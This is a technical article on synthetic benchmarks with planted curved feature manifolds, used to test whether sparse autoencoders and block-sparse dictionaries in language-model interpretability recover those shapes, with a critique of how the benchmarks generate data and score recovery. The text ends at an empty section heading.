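# Benchmarks with known geometry for testing whether dictionaries recover feature manifolds

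## What it means for a dictionary to recover a curved feature

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, the vector for one token of text has 4,096 entries. A single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so interpretability researchers often use dictionary learning to try to split the vector into more meaningful parts. An algorithm learns a large collection of directions, called the dictionary, so that a weighted sum of only a few of them comes close to any given activation vector. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

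Some concepts do not seem to fit along a single direction. Several language models represent the days of the week around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and other concepts appear to lie on helices or curved surfaces. Benchmarks with known geometry test how a dictionary handles such shapes. Researchers run the dictionary on data whose shape they already know and compare its output with that shape. The scores are meaningful only if researchers first define what it means to recover a circle using only straight lines.

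### Directions and superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, gave the idea behind most dictionaries its present form. Features are directions in activation space, and an activation vector is the sum of the active ones, each scaled by its value:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here fⱼ is a direction and aⱼ is its value, which is zero for most features on any one input. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly has to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because a readout of one feature also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it.

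Features that are rarely active can share a dimension with little error. The smallest example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, has two features in one dimension, one on the positive half of the line and the other on the negative half. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers each feature correctly unless both are active at once, which almost never happens when features are rare. The best linear readout recovers only half of the variance.

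The linear representation hypothesis claims that networks really work this way. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split it into two parts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that a model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute the first part and keep the second. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are), and count the weekday circle among the counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is hard to falsify because a single linear feature satisfies it.

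### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to undo the sum, starting from nothing but activation vectors. Its encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which yields one non-negative number, a latent, for every entry of the dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each latent by that entry's direction, the atom, and adds up the results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

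z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z holds the latents, the columns of W_dec are the atoms and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises, on average over the data,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents times a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Neither rule involves concepts or shapes, so researchers train for sparse reconstruction and hope that the atoms match the network's own features.

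### Two ways to count the dimensions of a circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by clustering the atoms of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and looking at what each cluster reconstructed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plot the days as a circle in Llama 3.1-8B too, using 420 prompts that vary the time and the day. Such a circle is a feature manifold, a low-dimensional, usually curved set of activation vectors that encodes the values of one concept. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word "manifold" is partly a hope, because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

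Such a shape has an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and the embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains it. The weekday circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because one angle θ locates a point, and embedding dimension 2, because its points (cos θ, sin θ) span a plane. For a helix the two dimensions are 1 and 3, and for a sphere 2 and 3. Each atom is a single direction, so the number of atoms needed to span a shape depends on its embedding dimension. This can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension, since a curve has intrinsic dimension 1 but can span dozens of dimensions.

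Engels and colleagues use a test of reducibility to argue against saving the strong linear hypothesis by splitting a circle into two features, a cosine and a sine. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its parts are statistically independent (their example is latitude and longitude) or never occur together (breeds of dog). A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are dependent, since knowing that cos θ is 1 fixes sin θ at 0, and they occur together, since both are nonzero almost everywhere whichever axes one picks.

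### From a sum of directions to a sum of shapes

If a concept can occupy a curve, the formula for activations has to change. Bhalla and colleagues call their version the additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ mᵢ, summed over the active i, with each mᵢ a point on manifold Mᵢ

Only a few manifolds are active on any input. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, one term in the sum might be the Tuesday point on the weekday circle and another a point near the cold end of a temperature curve. The linear hypothesis is the special case of this sparse sum in which every manifold is a ray, the set of non-negative multiples of one direction fᵢ. A point on the ray is aᵢfᵢ, so the sum becomes x = Σ aᵢfᵢ.

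*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same model and also assumes that each manifold lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. This is stricter than assuming low intrinsic dimension because, as noted above, a one-dimensional curve can wind through many dimensions. Both papers present the model as a hypothesis. They share several authors at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so their agreement is not independent support for the model.

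### Capture, tiling and dilution

Take one circle of radius 1, centred on the origin, somewhere in the activations. An SAE can represent it in at least three ways.

In subspace capture, one small fixed group of atoms spans the circle's plane and fires for every point on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove conditions under which this happens and count two atoms for a circle, with latents that follow cos θ and sin θ. But the latents of an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so two atoms reach only the wedge between them. Covering the whole circle requires a third atom or a dictionary that allows signed latents.

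In tiling, many atoms together cover the circle, and each is active on only part of it. A Tuesday atom, for example, fires only around Tuesday. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe something similar in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where families of sparse features divide up the curve that represents the character count. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

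Dilution is a mixed state, in which many redundant atoms with overlapping ranges fire for each point. On the weekday circle that might mean thirty atoms, eight of them active on Tuesday and six of those eight active again on Wednesday. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the Bhalla paper, the researchers report that SAEs trained on real activations end up here. One of their atoms fires at the cold end of a temperature curve and another at the hot end, with further atoms covering regions of different sizes. (The paper itself uses "tiling" as the umbrella term for this state and for the clean division, which it calls "shattering", so anyone comparing results across papers should check which sense applies.)

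Simple arithmetic on the circle shows why training does not naturally produce capture. If seven evenly spaced atoms cover the circle and only the nearest one fires, no point is more than 26 degrees from an atom, and a single active latent reconstructs 93.5% of the variance, averaged over the circle. With 24 atoms, it reconstructs 99.4%. Two perpendicular atoms reconstruct 100%, but both latents must be active almost everywhere, and their sizes add up to about 1.27 on average, compared with slightly less than 1 for a tile. Both the L1 penalty and a tight TopK budget therefore favour tiles, provided the dictionary has spare atoms. Engels and colleagues also argue that the sparsity penalty discourages the two-atom solution, so the SAE will probably learn many atoms in the circle's plane.

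### Presence, subspace and position

"The method recovered the circle" can mean several things. The method may have identified which factors are present in an activation, where on each factor the activation lies, or which subspace each factor occupies. Fel and colleagues separate the first two.

A method can get one of these right and miss the others. A latent that fires equally on all seven days recovers only presence. Another method may find the right plane but give the wrong position for Tuesday, because a second active manifold also has a component in that plane. Seven latents that each cover one weekday give a coarse position, but nothing in the dictionary marks them as parts of one shape, so someone has to group them afterwards. Some newer dictionaries select whole blocks of atoms to get all three at once. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a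 colour circle that switches on as a single unit, with the coordinates inside it free to vary.

Rotating the axes within the circle's plane changes every coordinate but leaves the reconstruction the same. No method can learn from reconstruction alone that Monday belongs at zero degrees, so a fair comparison of positions has to allow for rotation.

### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the data. Capture, a fine tiling and dilution can all score close to 1 on it. The measure fails even for straight features.

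Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when every feature was equally common.

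A dictionary can explain much more than 71% of the variance and still miss the true features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) got nearly perfect reconstruction from SAEs with an L1 penalty, on data with 256 planted directions in 64 dimensions, but none of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary. In the typical run, the median cosine similarity between a true feature and its best atom was 0.5 to 0.7, where 0.95 counted as a match. However, these SAEs were hardly sparse. By Plascencia's density figures, between 75 and 123 atoms fired on an average input, and 64 independent directions are enough to write any vector in that space, so accurate reconstruction was easy. A reconstruction score therefore carries very little information without the number of active latents beside it.

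Other common scores for real activations do not show whether a dictionary has recovered the true features. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on language-model activations with some components frozen at random values or held close to them. On a test of how interpretable the latents are, these SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improves whenever one widens the dictionary, lets more blocks fire or enlarges the blocks, so when designs are compared by reconstruction, the one with the most capacity scores best whatever the geometry. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of planted straight features, therefore scores reconstruction and feature recovery separately. It can score recovery only because the true directions are known.

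### Planted and natural answers

One source of known answers is planted data, where the experimenter picks the shapes, places them in a space of the desired size and adds up points from a few of them at a time. The experimenter knows every active set and every contribution mᵢ, and can therefore score presence, subspace and position separately. Failure on planted data counts heavily against a method, since a real network is unlikely to be easier. Success shows only that the method works on data built this way. For example, Fel and colleagues derive their block dictionaries from the assumption that activations are sums of points in small subspaces, then test them on data generated that way. This is a fair test of whether training finds the answer when the assumption holds, but it doesn't show whether real networks satisfy the assumption.

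Natural cases, such as weekdays, months and numbers in language models, come from networks that nobody designed to contain a particular shape. For weekdays, researchers know from the concept itself that the days have a fixed order and repeat, so they can check whether a recovered shape runs from Monday to Sunday and closes into a loop. But they do not know the circle's plane or radius, or how much of a given activation vector represents the weekday, and have to estimate these from the same activations they are trying to explain.

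Finding feature directions arranged in a ring does not prove that a model has a single circular feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage into 1,000 dimensions. Each month was a separate yes-or-no feature by construction, but the learned directions for the twelve months still formed a circle, because the months have a cyclic pattern of correlation in ordinary text. A dictionary that returned twelve separate month atoms for this autoencoder would be correct, yet a benchmark that took the ring as ground truth would penalize it for tiling. In language models, by contrast, Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles and found evidence that the models do use them as circles, at least for calendar arithmetic.

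## Building synthetic data with planted manifolds

Synthetic data with planted shapes remove this ambiguity. Bhalla et al. and Fel et al. use nearly the same method, which works for any shape that has a formula. Some settings make the data much easier than they look, and others favour one kind of dictionary, so the settings must be chosen carefully.

### The recipe

1. Choose the shapes and the number of copies of each. Each copy is one factor. Straight features enter as line segments.
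2. Write the parametric map γᵢ, which turns a position θ on the shape into bᵢ coordinates, where bᵢ is the embedding dimension. For a circle, γ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ).
3. Centre and rescale each factor. Draw a calibration sample (both papers use 50,000 points), compute its mean μᵢ and the root-mean-square distance σᵢ of the points from that mean, and from then on use γ̃ᵢ(θ) = (γᵢ(θ) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.
4. Embed the factor in the d-dimensional activation space. Fill a d × bᵢ matrix with Gaussian random numbers, make its columns perpendicular and of length 1 by QR decomposition, and transpose the result to get Vᵢ. The product γ̃ᵢ(θ)Vᵢ is a vector with d entries.
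5. For each sample, pick a small set S of active factors at random and a random position θᵢ on each.
6. Add up the contributions, with noise ε if the test calls for it: x = Σ γ̃ᵢ(θᵢ)Vᵢ + ε, summed over the i in S.
7. Store every contribution mᵢ = γ̃ᵢ(θᵢ)Vᵢ and the active mask, a table of which factors are active on which samples. Generate the evaluation set with a different random seed.

Step 3 changes only a shape's location and size, so a normalised torus keeps its proportions. Step 4 preserves every length and angle. Each shape therefore enters the sum undistorted, in its own randomly oriented subspace. The dictionary's only input is x, and the stored contributions and masks are used for scoring.

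### Which shapes to plant

Fel and colleagues use eight types of manifold, including the Möbius strip (a band whose ends meet after a half twist) and the Swiss roll (a sheet rolled into a spiral).

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension | Parametric map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 1 | 1 | (t) |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | (cos θ, sin θ) |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 | (r cos θ, r sin θ), with r the square root of a uniform random number |
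| Sphere | 2 | 3 | (sin φ cos θ, sin φ sin θ, cos φ) |
| Torus | 2 | 3 | ((R + r cos φ) cos θ, (R + r cos φ) sin θ, r sin φ) |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 | ((1 + t cos(φ/2)) cos φ, (1 + t cos(φ/2)) sin φ, t sin(φ/2)) |
| Swiss roll | 2 | 3 | (θ cos θ, h, θ sin θ) |
| Helix | 1 | 3 | (cos θ, sin θ, αθ) |

Some entries in the table are not single features by the reducibility test of Engels and colleagues. If the experimenter draws the height h of a Swiss roll independently of θ, the roll splits into a flat spiral and an independent straight feature. A dictionary that returned those two parts would arguably be right, since their only link is that they always switch on together, but it would score poorly on a benchmark that rewards recovering one three-dimensional object. A subspace filled with Gaussian coordinates has the same problem because, as Engels and colleagues point out, some rotation always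 makes such coordinates independent. A circle, a helix and the torus in the table do not have this problem.

Bhalla and colleagues give the torus an embedding dimension of 4 and call it a Clifford torus, which has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ), but the formula they print is for the three-dimensional doughnut in the table above. This affects the scores because the embedding dimension sets how many atoms the scorer allows for the shape. A true Clifford torus with independent angles is also reducible into two circles. Computing the rank of a sample of centred points is safer than relying on the shape's name.

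All of these shapes span four dimensions or fewer, and none of the benchmarks described here plants a curve that winds through many more. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) say in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that they do not know how such "ripples" would change their results. Adding higher harmonics, such as cos 2θ and sin 2θ, to a circle would be an easy way to find out.

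### How crowded the space is

Fel and colleagues plant 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half are segments, and the other half cycle through the seven curved types. Each sample has four active factors and no noise. They use 300,000 samples for training and 100,000 for evaluation.

The factors need more dimensions than the space has, even though there is only one factor per dimension, because each curved factor takes two or three. The 64 segments take 64 dimensions. One of each of the seven curved types takes 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 19. The 64 curved factors include nine of each type plus one extra circle, so they take 9 × 19 + 2 = 173. The total is 237, or 1.85 times the number of dimensions available. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as a sum of embedding dimensions greater than d, so these data qualify.

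Their own data contain eight manifold types in six variants each, which gives 48 factors in 128 dimensions. The embedding dimensions sum to 126 if each torus takes four dimensions and to 120 if it takes three. Both totals are below 128, so the randomly oriented subspaces are linearly independent, and one fixed matrix could separate all 48 contributions without using sparsity. That matrix would amplify noise badly, but the data contain almost none. Even though an SAE may not find this solution, results on these data are weak evidence about a network whose features need more dimensions than it has.

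The full set of factors can be crowded even when the few active in a single sample are not. In Fel and colleagues' data, four factors together use 7.4 dimensions on average and never more than 12. If the subspaces and the four active factors are known, least squares recovers each factor's contribution exactly. The hard part is learning the subspaces and identifying which four factors are active.

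### Other designs

The earliest of these benchmarks is much simpler. Engels and colleagues planted two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space to check that clustering the atoms of an SAE by cosine similarity would find them, and it did. The circles occupy four of the ten dimensions and cannot interfere with each other, so this tests the method under ideal conditions.

Michaud and colleagues planted one shape at a time, training SAEs on a circle, on hyperspheres (spheres in more dimensions), and then on shells in which the distance from the centre varies between 0.5 and 2. Each run lasted 12,000 steps with 2,048 points per step. Because each dataset contains only one shape, these runs can measure how many latents a dictionary uses for a shape but not whether it separates different shapes. To extend the results to sums of features, they assume that features lie in perpendicular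 subspaces and that each latent represents a single feature, so the total loss is the sum of the separate losses weighted by frequency. They acknowledge that real features violate both assumptions.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proposes a dictionary made of groups of atoms. As an illustration, Dalili and Mahdavi embed a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions with 5% noise and train dictionaries of 256 atoms. The TopK SAE may use four latents per input, and the grouped dictionary may use one group of four atoms. Because only one group is active per input, the set-up tests how a dictionary organises one shape, not whether it can separate several.

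Dalili and Mahdavi build data from sums of features that lie in flat subspaces instead of on curved shapes. They place 256 features of 1 to 16 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, give each the same frequency and average squared length, and activate four at a time. A second data set has 128 features of 1 to 8 dimensions, with eight active at a time. These features can have more dimensions than anything in the table of shapes, but they have no curvature to recover. The table below compares the main data sets in which several factors add up. Its figures for Dalili and Mahdavi assume equal numbers of features at each dimension from 1 to 16.

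| | Bhalla and colleagues | Dalili and Mahdavi | Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | 48 | 256 | 128 |
| Dimensions of the space | 128 | 768 | 128 |
| Sum of embedding dimensions | 120–126 | about 2,200 | 237 |
| Active factors per sample | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average dimensions in use per sample | about 10 | about 34 | about 7 |
| Noise | 10⁻⁵ per coordinate | 1% of squared length | none |
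| Training samples | 2,000,000 | about 12,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Appearances of each factor in training | about 167,000 | about 188,000 | about 9,400 |

The right sparsity for a dictionary depends on how many dimensions each sample uses, so four active factors can need more than four latents. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the budget of a TopK SAE with 4,096 atoms from 64 active latents to 32, slightly below the average number of dimensions in use, the SAE scattered its largest features over hundreds of atoms. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 atoms at nine budgets from 3 to 25 latents, some below the number of dimensions in use and some above it. Fel and colleagues report each dictionary at the best setting they found in a sweep. The best setting for one of their block dictionaries was 256 blocks of four atoms with four blocks active, which matches the number of planted factors in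 each sample. Nobody knows that number for a real network, so scores at other settings would be useful too.

### Size, radius and sampling

Without the rescaling in step 3, the largest shapes would take most of the dictionary's capacity. The outer edge of Bhalla and colleagues' largest Swiss roll is about 14 units from its axis, so the squared distance there is about 200, compared with 0.25 on their smallest circle. Since training minimises squared error, a small relative error on the roll would add more to the loss than missing the circle entirely. The SAE would treat the circle as noise, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that circles are harder to recover than Swiss rolls.

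Rescaling also removes some of the variety the experimenter puts in. Bhalla and colleagues give their circles six radii between 0.5 and 3, but after step 3 all six are the same unit circle. Their spheres also become identical to one another, as do their disks and their segments. Only the tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices still vary in shape.

Rescaling also doesn't balance the directions within a shape, because it multiplies all of them by the same number. The helices of Bhalla and colleagues make three turns with a pitch α between 0.1 and 0.6. At α = 0.6, about 91% of the variance lies along the axis, so a dictionary could reconstruct that much by representing the helix as a straight line. At α = 0.1, the axis accounts for only 23%. A pitch of about 0.13 gives the three coordinates equal variance, which makes the reconstruction score a much better test of whether the dictionary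 found the curve.

A centred segment is no longer a ray, because it runs through zero and takes both signs. An ordinary SAE therefore needs two atoms for it, one for each sign. Half of Fel and colleagues' factors are segments, so they allow negative latents in their TopK baseline to keep the comparison fair. A centred segment can also lie close to zero while active. On about 6% of the samples where it is marked as active in the mask, its contribution is less than a tenth of its typical size, and a method that reports it as absent is penalised for an error that hardly matters. This cannot happen with circles and spheres, because they stay at a constant distance from zero.

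That constant distance may be the most consequential choice. Michaud and colleagues found that their SAEs could keep reducing the loss by tiling a hypersphere of fixed radius, but stopped at about two latents per dimension when the radius varied. They consider a varying radius more realistic, partly because Engels and colleagues saw one in language models. The normalised circles and spheres of Bhalla and colleagues and of Fel and colleagues all have a fixed radius, so their data may encourage tiling more than real activations do. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Michaud and colleagues used SAEs with a sparsity penalty and the other two groups used TopK. Multiplying each contribution by a random intensity would show whether a fixed radius encourages tiling in a given dictionary. This turns a circle into a flat ring, which raises its intrinsic dimension from 1 to 2 but leaves its embedding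 dimension at 2.

"Uniform" sampling can mean uniform in the angles or uniform over the surface. Drawing both angles of a sphere uniformly crowds points together at the poles and puts half of the variance, rather than a third, along the polar axis. A dictionary then gains more from that direction than from the other two only because of how the points were sampled. Drawing cos φ uniformly fixes this, and the square root in the formula for the disk does the same job there. In high-dimensional shells, points spread evenly by volume barely vary in radius because much of the volume is near the outer edge. In eight dimensions, for example, 57% of the volume between radii 0.5 and 2 lies beyond 1.8. Drawing the direction and the radius separately works better.

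The number of samples limits what any method could learn. Each of Fel and colleagues' factors appears about 9,400 times in training, which covers a circle densely and gives a sphere or torus nearly 100 points along each of its two coordinates. Each of Dalili and Mahdavi's features appears about 188,000 times, but in 16 dimensions that is roughly two points per axis, which is plenty for finding a flat subspace but would not be enough to learn a complicated surface that filled those dimensions.

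### Noise and overlap

Bhalla et al. and Fel et al. use little or no noise because they want to measure how a dictionary organises shapes rather than how well it removes noise. This is a sensible starting point, but solutions that would fail in practice, such as the fixed matrix described above, can score well on noiseless data, so a second run with noise is worthwhile.

Noise spread evenly over all directions disturbs a planted shape less than the total noise level suggests. In a 768-dimensional space, only 2/768 of the noise variance, or 0.3%, falls in the plane of any one circle. The noise mainly adds variance that the dictionary cannot predict and may waste latents on. Noise concentrated in a few directions, or a background component present in every sample, would be a harder test and probably closer to real activations.

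Other active factors disturb a shape more. In the data of Fel and colleagues, a subspace of dimension b picks up, on average, b/128 of the variance of each other active factor. Three other factors are active at the same time, and over all the planted factors their leakage comes to about 4.3% of a factor's own variance. A dictionary that has learned every subspace perfectly and always picks the right four would therefore still reconstruct only about 96% of the variance if it estimates each contribution by projecting the activation onto the corresponding subspace. Small gaps between good dictionaries on these data can reflect how well they correct for overlap rather than how well they found the shapes.

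The largest overlap between subspaces matters as well as the average. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a condition from signal processing that guarantees a standard greedy algorithm will find the active blocks of a known dictionary when the data have no noise. With s active blocks, the condition is s < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest cosine between unit vectors in two different subspaces. For four active blocks, μ must be below 1/7, or about 0.14. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09, but among the thousands of pairs in a set of 128 factors, the largest is above 0.3. The data of Fel and colleagues therefore fall outside the guarantee. Recovery may still be possible, because the condition covers the worst case, but failure on a few factors with large overlaps need not count against a dictionary.

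The test by Engels and colleagues uses perpendicular subspaces, which removes the overlap between factors and much of the difficulty. It is not obvious where real networks lie between perpendicular and random subspaces. Fel and colleagues expect training to push apart the subspaces of features that are often active together, which would make random subspaces a harder test than real networks. Related concepts might also share directions because they are related, and random placement almost never produces that. An experimenter can cover both cases by setting the overlap between chosen pairs of factors and plotting recovery against it.

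### Which factors appear together

Bhalla and colleagues and Fel and colleagues choose the four active factors uniformly at random, so every factor is equally common and no two are especially likely to appear together. Real features differ enormously in frequency, and in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies sharply reduced what TopK recovered. Equal frequencies also hide a risk that Michaud and colleagues describe, in which an SAE uses its spare latents to tile a common manifold and never learns rarer features. In one of their simulations, a single very common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them discovered only 3 million features.

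Independent factors make the test especially easy for methods that group atoms by how often they fire together. Bhalla and colleagues warn that two atoms may fire together because they represent the same manifold or because their concepts tend to occur in the same text. They designed their grouping method to tell these cases apart. However, the second case can hardly arise in their synthetic data, so success there leaves that ability untested.

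Fixing the number of active factors in each sample at four is another simplification, and it suits dictionaries that always activate the same number of latents or blocks. Switching each factor on independently with a small probability would make the number vary from sample to sample, as it presumably does in a real network.

SynthSAEBench goes much further in this direction. It plants a large number of features, correlates them with one another, and arranges some in hierarchies, where a specific feature appears only when a more general one does. But all of its features are straight, so it cannot test how a dictionary represents a circle. A manifold benchmark could borrow all three properties by changing only step 5 of the recipe, which leaves the shapes the same. To correlate the factors, one could draw a set of correlated Gaussian numbers for each sample, one per factor, and activate each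 factor whose number exceeds its threshold. A higher threshold makes the factor rarer. For a hierarchy, a weekday circle might appear only when a straight feature for "date" is active.

Experimenters can also use correlation to create decoys. For example, they could plant twelve straight features in a ring, like the month directions of Prieto and colleagues, make neighbours tend to appear together, and check that a method does not report them as one circular feature. The 64 segments in the data of Fel and colleagues are a weaker version of this control, because they are independent of each other and a method is therefore unlikely to merge them.

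Unlike straight yes-or-no features, curved features can correlate in their positions as well as in when they appear. A sentence about January is more likely to mention cold weather, so a point on a month circle carries information about the point on a temperature curve. Bhalla and colleagues draw all positions independently, as do Fel and colleagues. A modest correlation would be more realistic without changing the planted answer. If the month fixed the temperature exactly and the two always appeared together, they would trace a single curve, and by the test of Engels and colleagues the right answer would be one feature instead of two.

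## Scoring recovery against the planted shape

Planted data include every contribution mᵢ and every active mask, so scoring means comparing part of a dictionary's output with the contribution it should equal. Choosing that part is hard because nothing in a trained dictionary shows which factor a block or atom belongs to. Different ways of assigning blocks or atoms to factors can give the same dictionary very different scores.

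### Per-block R²

Fel and colleagues score each planted factor i in five steps.

1. Run the evaluation set through the dictionary and keep the latents.
2. Find the block whose firing best predicts the active mask of factor i.
3. Keep only the samples on which factor i is active.
4. Set all other blocks to zero and decode, which gives an estimate m̂ᵢ of the factor's contribution.
5. Compute R²(i) = 1 − Σ‖mᵢ − m̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖mᵢ − m̄ᵢ‖², where both sums run over the samples from step 3 and m̄ᵢ is the mean true contribution.

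A score of 1 means that one block returns the factor's contribution on every sample. A block that always outputs the mean scores 0, so detecting only that the factor is present does not raise the score. The score can be negative. Unlike the explained variance of the whole activation, it does not count what other blocks reconstruct.

An SAE has no blocks, so Fel and colleagues let it use the bᵢ atoms that best fit the factor, one for each embedding dimension. This matters a lot because a single non-negative atom can explain at most half the variance of a centred segment and a quarter of the variance of a circle. When half the factors are segments, an SAE with non-negative latents scored one atom at a time can therefore average at most a little under 0.4, however well it has learned the data. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, an independent rerun of the benchmark, reports 0.36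 for raw SAE atoms. Fel and colleagues got 0.53 with signed latents and bᵢ atoms per factor. If the rerun used ordinary non-negative latents, its lower figure may reflect the scoring rule more than the SAE.

### Choosing the ceiling

Fel and colleagues compare these scores with an oracle that knows the true subspaces of the active factors and solves for their contributions by least squares. It reaches about 0.99, and their block dictionaries reach 0.93 to 0.97. (On noiseless data, exact least squares should give 1, so the missing 1% presumably comes from the numerical procedure.)

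The oracle has an advantage over a trained dictionary because it is given the identities of the four active factors and solves a new system of equations for every sample, whereas the dictionary computes its latents in a single pass. The limit of about 0.96 calculated above for projection onto perfect subspaces is a fairer comparison, and a block dictionary that reaches it may have no room left to improve its subspaces.

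One can test whether the encoder is limiting the score by keeping the trained atoms and replacing the encoder with least squares over the blocks matched to the active factors. If the score rises to the ceiling, the dictionary was right and the encoder caused the low score. Bhalla and colleagues also separate the dictionary from the encoder in their theory, since their proof of subspace capture assumes that a standard sparse-recovery algorithm computes the latents, not the SAE's own encoder.

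The scale also needs a low-end baseline, which the best single direction can provide. It scores 0.5 on a circle, 0.33 on an evenly covered sphere, and 0.91 on the most stretched helix described above. Blocks with too few dimensions also have a lower maximum score. For example, a two-dimensional block cannot score above 0.67 on the sphere.

### When the matching goes wrong

Per-block R² is computed only on samples where the factor is present, so it hardly penalises a block that several factors share. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* found up to three straight features sharing one three-dimensional block. Suppose three of the 64 segments in Fel and colleagues' data shared a block this way. When one is active, each of the other two is active on only 3/127 of samples, or 2.4%, so the block usually outputs only the segment being scored. Sharing then lowers each segment's R² by about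 5 points, which is small enough that all three would count as recovered.

Precision reveals the merger, because any given segment is active in only about a third of the samples on which the block fires. Counting how many factors are matched to the same block also works. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) measures mixing more directly with an "amodularity index". For each latent, it takes the partial correlation with each of two sources, controlling for the other, and keeps the smaller absolute value. The index is the average of these values over latents, and it is zero when every latent depends on only one source. For circles, the sources have to be the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, because a latent that follows cos θ has zero linear correlation with an angle θ drawn uniformly between −π and π. A latent that mixes the two coordinates of one circle still represents a single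 factor, so only mixing between factors should count.

The opposite error is splitting, which happened in the rerun when two blocks covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same factor's shape. If the better block scores 0.5, the rest of the shape could be in a second block or missing altogether, so the rerun also measured how many blocks each factor needed to exceed an R² of 0.8. Each factor needed one, two, or more than eight, and those that needed more than eight were treated as not recovered.

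Matching by firing is also unreliable when factors are correlated. If two factors always appear together, their two blocks predict both masks equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Matching each factor to the block with the highest R² avoids this, but the highest R² among several hundred blocks will be slightly inflated by chance. Choosing the block on half of the evaluation data and scoring it on the other half removes that bias.

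### Scores for a dictionary of single atoms

Restricted R² directly tests subspace capture. For each factor, Bhalla and colleagues keep the samples on which it is active and find the atom whose direction explains the most variance of the true contributions. They remove that direction from the contributions, pick the atom that explains the most of what remains, and continue until they have n atoms. Then they set all other latents to zero, decode, and compute R² as above. They report this R² for n from two below the embedding dimension to two above it. A score near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates that the atoms capture the factor's subspace.

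The procedure selects atoms by direction but scores them with the latents the SAE produces. This gives some dictionaries with non-negative latents too low a score. For example, four atoms that point both ways along two perpendicular axes can represent a circle exactly, with two active at a time. The procedure picks one atom from each axis, which leaves no variance to explain, so it never picks their opposites. The two chosen atoms score 0.5, and the dictionary appears to have failed. Selecting atoms by how much their decoded output improves R² would avoid this problem.

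Two other measures describe how an SAE divides a shape. Support size is the number of atoms that fire on at least 10% of a factor's points, after discarding each atom's weakest activations. Receptive-field spread is the average distance between pairs of points on which an atom fires, divided by the average distance between pairs of points on the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues report the median spread over the atoms in the support. Capture should give a support size close to the embedding dimension and a spread near 1. Tiling with sharp boundaries gives more atoms with a small spread, and dilution gives many atoms with overlapping ranges.

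The 10% threshold excludes atoms that belong to other factors, because with four of 48 factors active, any other factor is present in only 3/47 (6.4%) of the samples that contain the factor being scored. But the threshold also excludes atoms that each cover a small part of the manifold. If more than ten atoms divide a circle equally, each fires on less than 10% of it, and the support size is zero. Counting atoms that fire much more often when the factor is present than when it is absent would keep these atoms and still exclude most unrelated ones.

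### A circle covered by n atoms

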